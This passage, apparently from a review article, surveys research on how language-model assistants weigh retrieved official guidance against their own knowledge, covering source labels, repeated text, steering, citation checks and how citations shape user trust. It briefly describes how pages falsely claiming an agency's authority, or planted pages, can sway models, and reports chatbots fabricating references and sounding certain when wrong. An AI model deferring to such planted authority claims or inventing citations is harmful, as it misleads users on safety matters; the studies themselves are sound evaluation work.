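| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instruction made the biggest difference. Every model used only the document when told to. When told to use their own knowledge instead, the three commercial models almost always ignored the document, but the two open-weight models were much worse at following this instruction.

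With no instruction, the models followed a false sentence nearly every time, and a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. When the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model still switched to the document's answer 98% of the time, even on questions it had first answered correctly. Models kept their own answer more often when they had given it in an earlier turn and the fact was well known. With its answer in an earlier turn, GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of obscure facts and 71% of famous ones.

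This suggests that an assistant should search before it answers. If it tells the cook from memory that four minutes at 150°F is enough and then finds the official chart, it is somewhat more likely to keep its first answer, particularly if that figure was common in its training text.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five small open-weight models. They asked each model the same question in several ways and kept an answer only if the model gave it consistently and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributed them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

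The tasks used the same passages, but contradiction made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence. When models had to read the passage and answer from it, they all did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, by about 31 percentage points between agreeing and absurd passages.

In the reverse task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and only 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The last score is less bad than it sounds, because these questions had more than one defensible answer and a "wrong" reply meant that the model had switched to another of them.

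The two studies seem to conflict on the reading task, since GPT-5.5 always followed the document when told to and GPT-5.2 often did not. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences that stated the answer, so using one was close to copying, which Sun and colleagues also found was easy for models. Their reading task used longer passages and required some inference. Official guidance can require either copying or inference. An assistant can copy "Cook all poultry to 165°F" but has to work out the answer for the refrigerator outlet in Cary.

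The studies also differ on how well a model can ignore a document. GPT-5.5 followed only 6% of false documents when told to use its own knowledge, far less often than GPT-5.2 followed plausible passages. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the false answers were names drawn at random, some of them absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. An outdated agency page is much more like the plausible passages.

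Sun and colleagues also gave models two passages that disagreed and asked them to report both answers. When both passages were plausible, the models scored between 41 and 61 out of 100, with GPT-5.2 at 59.7. These scores are poor, and assistants need this skill whenever competent agencies disagree, as they do about chicken.

Builders can do several things about both conflicts. The simplest is to keep unreliable pages out of the model's input altogether.

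### Restricting retrieval to chosen texts

If the library holds only agency texts, the model can't choose a barbecue blog over FSIS or be given five copies of the same old recipe. Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues tested a similar setup in *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, a trial published in 2025. For each question, they used retrieval-augmented generation to give Llama 3 five passages from a library of about 15,000 words from the American Heart Association's dietary guidelines and website.

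They asked this system 30 questions about diet and heart disease, three times each, and did the same with ordinary Llama 3, GPT-4o and the search assistant Perplexity. Three reviewers scored the answers, and the table shows the average scores.

| Measure | Llama 3 with guidelines | Llama 3 alone | GPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Consistent when asked again (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
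| Potentially harmful (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cites the guidelines with a working link (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Many of the harmful answers gave a firm figure that should have depended on the person, such as one egg a day or 1,600 to 1,700 calories. Perplexity's search did not guarantee good sources. When asked about high-protein snacks for heart health, Perplexity cited eight Yelp pages, a runner's blog and three commercial sites.

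The gain over ordinary Llama 3 is convincing because both systems use the same model. But the version with the library also had a sample answer to imitate and an instruction to send people to a dietitian when the passages didn't cover the question, which may explain some of the improvement. The reviewers, three of the paper's authors, marked every answer against guidelines that only one system had been given. The difference in harm was statistically clear only against ordinary Llama 3, not against GPT-4o or Perplexity. The association is also a private charity, not a public body.

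The perfect score for citing the guidelines meant that each answer cited a genuine guideline with a working link, not that the advice matched the guideline. The same system linked to a nonexistent CDC page on protein. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably all do better, perhaps by enough to shrink the gap.

OpenAI now offers developers a commercial version of this idea. On 24 November 2026 it released healthcare configurations of models including Astra and Sol, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements. With web search turned on, the configured models can search a dedicated healthcare index and summarise the evidence with citations. OpenAI says they don't replace professional medical judgement. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

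Eight days earlier, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* had promised better clinical answers in the company's product for healthcare organizations. That product's help page, *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, says it draws on peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health sources. An assistant built this way is closer to weighing official guidance as evidence than to following it by default, because agency advice is one of several kinds of source it uses. Its citations include details such as the title, journal, authors and publication date, which let a doctor check a study but don't show whether a recommendation is still in force or which country it applies to.

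That gap affects any restricted library. If the library keeps old versions of FSIS's poultry guideline, the conflict is between two pages from the same agency instead of between a page and a blog, so a preference for government sources doesn't help. A library can also be too small. The heart association's texts gave explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 questions, partly because the people who built the library also wrote the questions. People at home ask about whatever situation they face, which the library may not cover.

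### Labelling passages with issuer, date and place

Software can put a label above each passage before the model reads it, such as "US Department of Agriculture, current since 24 May 2011, advice for home cooks in the United States". The model can use the label to choose between passages that disagree, and the assistant can use it to tell the user where and when the advice applies.

Experiments with fictional sources suggest that source labels influence models' answers, though not always strongly. All thirteen models responded to the labels, but for Google's small Gemma-3-4B, naming a government agency instead of a social media user moved the answer by only 3.4 points. When two newspapers disagreed about someone, most models only slightly favoured the paper from that person's area. Such a weak preference for local sources may be sensible for news, but not for wiring rules. An assistant's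 developer who knows that the house is in Cary should use ordinary code to remove Austin's rules from the search results, rather than rely on the model to weigh the labels.

A date label has a similar limit because the newest document isn't always the one in force, as the vaccine dispute showed. Documents need to be labeled "in force" or "suspended", and somebody has to keep those labels up to date.

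False labels are a bigger danger. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 open-weight models accepted false versions of 3,462 facts, each phrased in 19 ways. Phrasings that appealed to an authority, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London", were among the most persuasive. Formal language also worked well, while "might be" and "my brother believes" did not. Bigger models accepted falsehoods less often than smaller ones, but they were still more likely to accept the most official-sounding ones.

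Anyone can write "according to the USDA" on a web page, so the label naming a passage's source should come from the builder's record of where the software fetched it, never from the passage itself. The model should also be able to tell that label apart from the passage's text. Otherwise, a model trained to defer to official sources will also learn to defer to people who imitate them.

### Instructing, training and steering the model

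Builders can also change how much weight the model gives to the passages, most easily with an instruction. This seems to be enough for a single clear document, but it is less effective when information is repeated. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let "simple repetition of information" influence the choice. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking.

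They had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B and trained it to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the original would have answered without the repeat. If *U* is the prompt without repetition and *R* the same prompt with one table repeated, training minimised

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(original on *U*, copy on *U*) + 0.8 × *D*(original on *U*, copy on *R*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences in place, and the second penalises it for being swayed by the repeat.

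Training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used two unseen types, government agencies and social media users. Repeating a table with no source moved the original model's preference 45.9 points away from the government table. With an added instruction to consider credibility, the trained model's preference moved by 9.6 points, a 79.2% reduction. The model kept 21.5 points of its earlier 29.6-point preference for government over no source.

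This result is encouraging but narrow. Gemma-3-4B is very small by current standards, and in this artificial setting a developer could have just deleted the duplicate table. Real copies are rarely identical, and some repetition deserves weight. The trained model learned to discount repeated text, but nobody has shown that it can tell a second independent review from a copy of the first.

A more direct method is steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it runs. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" on their own, then again after a false sentence naming Lyon. At one layer of the model, they averaged its internal state over the questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction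 in the model's internal state. They could then change the state *h* at the end of a new prompt to

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards its own knowledge and a negative one towards the document. On one set of questions with altered passages, a negative *α* raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 36.7% to 56% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A positive *α* raised Gemma-2-9B's use of its own knowledge from 32.8% to 80.9%.

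Before any steering, these models followed the document about half the time or less, far below the rates in the three-regimes study. But the models were smaller, and the passages were genuine ones with a name swapped, which models in the earlier research had tended not to follow. The studies' findings are therefore more consistent than they look from the percentages alone.

The same direction helped on other tasks without being refitted. Llama's score rose from 62 to 82 on a test that required models to use deliberately false documents. The four models gained only one to three points on a test with long, stale or noisy web passages, which is closer to what an assistant finds. They also improved slightly at following explicit rules, but the rules covered things like length and layout, not safety.

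When there is no conflict, steering towards documents makes the models less accurate. On questions they had answered perfectly, it cut accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Like AdaCAD, it also increases reliance on the passage whether it is right or wrong. A builder could reasonably use steering with a library of checked pages but not with the open web, where it would increase reliance on a planted page as much as on an agency's. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't do it, although the model's developer could.

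### Checking that the cited passage supports the answer

After the model writes its answer, software can check the citations. The easiest check is to open each link, which would have caught the invented CDC page on protein. The next is to see whether the cited passage states the claim. Developers often use a second model for this, because people would take too long to read thousands of answers.

The judge model's own knowledge can interfere with its grading. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The model being tested said yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

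In the motor oil example, the judge was supposed to compare an answer with an expected one, but it decided whether the advice was good instead. A judge that had learned the old pork temperature might likewise reject "145°F and a three-minute rest", even though it matches the cited page exactly. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people themselves. Stronger judges may do better, though Sun and colleagues suspect the problem could grow, since GPT-5.2 had more firmly held answers than the smaller models.

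For numbers, a builder can avoid much of this with ordinary code that checks whether the temperature in the answer appears in the cited passage next to the right food and unit. A separate model can then check whether the answer is safe. If the page does recommend something dangerous, such as motor oil, the builder can learn both that the answer matches its source and that it is unsafe.

An answer can pass a citation check and still be unsafe. USDA's page fully supports "Cook pork chops to 145°F," but that answer leaves out the three-minute rest. The check must also list the conditions in the source passage and look for each one in the answer. Even then, an accurate summary of a page that the agency has withdrawn will pass.

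### Whether models follow the guidance that applies

In the simplest case, where current models are given one short document that states the answer and are told to use it, they almost always do. A developer who already knows which page applies can expect the assistant to pass on the figure from that page.

Models can't yet be relied on to find the page that applies. The evidence on how they choose between sources comes from older open-weight models that answered with a single letter. Those models preferred government sources, though repetition could reverse that preference, and they rarely answered that the evidence was unclear. Newer models that reason before answering may do much better, but nobody seems to have published a test with real agency texts. Until someone does, it is safer to have ordinary software filter pages by place and status, and have the model explain those that remain.

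The missing experiment would use the kinds of pages an assistant finds in practice. For pork, these would include the current USDA page, the version from before 2011, recipes that repeat the old temperature, and a summary that gives 145°F but omits the rest time. For the refrigerator outlet, they would include two editions of the electrical code and a state amendment. Researchers would change one thing at a time, such as the number of old recipes, the order of the pages, or whether the assistant had already answered from memory.

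Tests should also swap the source names. If a model accepts a passage labelled "FSIS" but rejects the same passage labelled as a blog, the difference reflects the weight it gives to the agency's name. Repeating the test with real agencies that have good and bad records on a subject would show whether that weight follows the record. Fictional agencies have no record, so they can't be used to test this.

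Some test cases should include an official page that is wrong or out of date, with enough evidence in the other pages to show it. Otherwise, an assistant that blindly copied every government page would get full marks. Other cases should leave out the user's location, as in the proposed wiring test. Subject experts should mark the answers and count one as correct only if it has the figure, the conditions and the right place.

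## How citing an agency affects what users believe

Even if an assistant finds the right page and copies it accurately, the reader still has to decide how much to believe the answer. Naming the agency helps if it makes readers more confident in answers that are likely to be right, but if it makes them more confident in every answer, they have less reason to check the wrong ones.

### The model's calibration and the user's

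Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters for users as well as models. A model can be well calibrated while its users are not, because they usually see its words and not its probabilities.

Suppose a model answers 100 safety questions, with 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 60% confidence in the other 50. It writes all of them in the same assured tone, so the user is 95% sure of each one.

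| Answers | Model's confidence | User's confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Other 50 | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Average error | 5 points | 25 points | |

The bottom row is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence and work out

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|).

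The model is off by 10 points on half its answers and by 0 on the rest, so its average error is 5 points. The user expects 95 right answers but gets 70.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of calibration in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 American participants each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. In one illustration, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, while a person who has read its explanation gives it 95%.

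With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were much further from the truth than the models' own probabilities. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models had more confidence in the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for people and 50% for guessing.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. But assistants still mostly answer in prose without showing a probability, so users have to judge an answer by how it sounds and what it cites.

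### Citations and trust

The largest of these experiments, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search questions. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews and had the same wording for everyone, but some people saw them as ordinary search results, some as plain AI answers, and some as AI answers with an extra feature such as references. Participants then rated the answers on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and bias.

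People trusted the AI answer more and were more willing to share it when it included references. The increase in trust was the same whether the references were valid, invented or broken. References had more effect on people without a college degree than on graduates, and more on Democrats than on Republicans.

These results may not apply to household safety. References had a statistically clear effect on trust for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the question about how often adults need vaccines, which was the closest of the nine to official safety advice.

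In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, while others got links from earlier participants' questions. Answers with one citation scored higher than answers with none, but five citations did no better than one. The effect was small, since the published test implies that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

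Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with irrelevant links less than answers with relevant ones. This may be because a link about a different subject is easier to spot than a plausible invented reference. But people hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 cases, or about 10%. When they did check an irrelevant citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Irrelevant citations therefore seem to raise trust mainly when people don't check them.

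A label can affect trust even without a link. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people rated their trust in health information at an average of 4.04 out of 5 when the label credited human professionals and 3.82 when it credited AI. The label affected trust more than who actually wrote the text.

None of these experiments varied whether the answer named a government agency. Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same cooking advice credited to the USDA, a university, a recipe site or nobody, and changing the temperature to a dangerous one in half the cases. They should measure how much more often people accept the safe temperature than the dangerous one. Average trust would be a poor measure because it would rise even if the agency's name only made people more gullible.

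### Stated uncertainty, length and disclaimers

In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. People had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. An assistant that adds a source, a date and a reason may therefore make its answer more persuasive just by making it longer.

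Steyvers and colleagues simulated uncertain wording that matched the model's own confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. People's calibration improved considerably, but their answers to the exam questions did not. Across those experiments, when people rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has a better source, so an assistant that says it is unsure about a poisoning should also give the poison center's number.

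Other ways of showing uncertainty have done less well. Li and Aral highlighted parts of some answers, using either orange for low confidence alone or orange for low and green for high. Both versions reduced trust, including on the vaccine question.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether people relied on a model at the right times. Its 400 participants solved law-school logic puzzles and estimated how many beans were in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. Of the three measures tested, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance. A disclaimer helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice on the logic puzzles, but not on the bean estimates. Replacing the direct answer with hints made people better at relying on themselves, but they took much longer.

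These measures generally made people rely less on the model, whether it was right or wrong. That is a bad tradeoff for safety advice that is usually correct. A parent who has read "AI can make mistakes" above every answer may ignore the disclaimer or, worse, hesitate to follow sound first aid advice.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident by making an AI system seem honest. The evidence for this is thin. On a five-point scale, 52 participants rated how much disclaimers had influenced them, and the average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 for no disclaimer. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the ratings probably don't measure much, since participants reported being influenced even when there was no disclaimer. The claim about honesty rests on a few participants' comments.

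### How often the source supports the answer

If citations make people more trusting, it matters whether the cited pages support the answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A link to a real USDA page shows only that the source exists.

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September and examined the resulting AI Overviews. Of the 12,175 statements they could check against the cited pages, their software found support for 47.1%. Human checkers were more lenient on a sample, so the team estimates that 56.7% were supported, plus or minus about 12 points. As an example of an unsupported statement, one overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after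 a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Compared with Google's ordinary results, Overviews also cited commercial health sites more often and academic and government sites less often.

Agnoli and colleagues found that citations did not predict how accurate an overview was. They had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no higher than those with poorly supported ones. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The presence of citations therefore gave readers no good reason to trust an overview more.

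The overviews' scores are low partly because the criteria were written for longer answers, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. But where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made one. The overviews did better at urgency, sending people to care appropriately in 94.9% of emergency questions.

Earlier audits can sound worse because they count whole answers instead of statements. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises research in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources. That figure is compatible with a 56.7% chance of support for each statement. If an answer contains four statements and the errors are independent, all four will have support only about 10% of the time.

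Models that write references from memory sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested three models on specialist questions about intensive care for brain injuries. GPT-5.3 invented references in 27% of its outputs, DeepSeek-V3 in 8% and Grok-4 in 50%. These references were to journal articles, which are probably harder to recall than a well-known agency's advice on chicken.

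An audit conducted in February 2025 and published in *BMJ Open* rated about half of chatbots' health answers problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* lists the chatbots as Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, without version numbers. Two experts in each subject rated each chatbot's answers to 50 questions, including some on vaccines and nutrition. According to CIDRAP, they considered 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, and the median completeness score was 40%. That score measures the quality of the references, not the share of claims they supported.

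Because the researchers designed the questions to mislead, the 50% figure probably overstates how often an ordinary question got a bad answer, even in early 2025. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They nearly always sounded certain and refused only two of the 250 questions, so a reader couldn't have told good answers from bad ones by their tone.

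### When people distrust the agency

An agency's name can also make people reject correct advice. Suppose a parent who thinks the CDC is corrupt asks whether a baby should have the rotavirus vaccine. "The CDC recommends it" may discourage the parent, although pediatricians recommend it too. After the dispute over the vaccine schedule, some people who trusted the agency in 2024 may distrust its present leaders, while others may have come to trust it.

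Trusting an agency too little is a calibration error, just as trusting it too much is. If an agency is right 90% of the time, a person who is certain it is right is off by 10 points, and a person who gives it a 40% chance of being right is off by 50. These errors can cancel out in an average. If half of the agency's audience is certain of its advice and the other half gives it an 80% chance of being right, average trust is 90%, even though everyone is off by 10 points.

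Whether naming the agency leads more people to follow good advice depends on how many distrust it and how strongly they react. Suppose 70% of people would follow the advice with no name attached. The name raises that to 80% among people who trust the agency and lowers it to 50% among those who don't. If *d* is the share who distrust it, the overall change in percentage points is

10(1 − *d*) − 20*d*, or 10 − 30*d*.

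Naming the agency helps if fewer than a third of people distrust it and hurts if more do. These numbers are invented. A poll on trust in the agency could estimate *d*, the share of people who distrust it, but only roughly, because people who reject the CDC's vaccine advice may still accept the USDA's temperature for pork, or the CDC's own advice on washing hands. Developers would also need an experiment to measure how people who trust the agency and people who distrust it react to its name.

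An assistant should not leave out the agency's name for users it guesses distrust the agency, because people are entitled to know where safety advice comes from and the assistant would often guess wrong. It is better to give everyone the reason first and the agency second, and to mention other competent bodies that agree. A parent who distrusts the CDC can then still consider what rotavirus does to a small baby.

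### One answer, three ways

Suppose an American cook asks what temperature a pork chop should reach. The replies below give the same instruction, each with more information about its source than the last.

| Version | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | "Cook pork chops to 145°F, then rest them for three minutes." | 11 |
| Agency's name | "The USDA recommends cooking pork chops to 145°F, then resting them for three minutes." | 14 |
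| Full account | "Cook pork chops to 145°F, then rest them for three minutes. This has been the US Department of Agriculture's advice to American home cooks since May 2011. The meat stays hot as it rests, which kills more bacteria. Ground pork still needs 160°F. If you aren't sure your thermometer is accurate, cook the chops a little longer." | 57 |

If an assistant gives a cooking temperature without citing an agency, the cook can judge it only by the assistant's tone and general reputation. A cook whose old recipe says 160°F cannot tell which figure is newer and may conclude that the assistant has made a mistake.

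The experiments on citations suggest that many people would believe the version that names the agency a little more. They may also assume that the assistant has just looked up the advice and that it is current. Naming the agency doesn't guarantee either. If the assistant had misremembered the temperature as 135°F, the sentence would sound just as official.

The full account explains why the current figure differs from the 160°F a cook may remember. It also shows a reader in Britain that the advice is American, and gives someone who distrusts the department a reason they can judge on its merits. The doubt at the end is about something the cook can check, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. But a false account with an equally precise date and plausible reason would probably be more convincing than a false figure alone. An assistant should therefore give the full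 account only when it can read the source page as it writes, and should link to that page.

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the full account takes 14 seconds to read and the bare figure takes three. The difference matters little to someone cooking dinner, but it matters more to a parent whose child has just splashed drain cleaner in an eye. The reply to that parent should start "Rinse the eye under running water now, and keep going for 15 to 20 minutes", which takes about four seconds to read. The average overview in Agnoli and colleagues' study was 283 words, which would take more than a minute to read, or nearly two if a voice assistant read it aloud at 150 words a minute.

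The poison center's name and number should come right after the instruction to rinse, because someone else can call while the water runs. The source of the first aid advice, its date and the reason for it can go at the end of the message, where the parent can read them after the rinsing has started.
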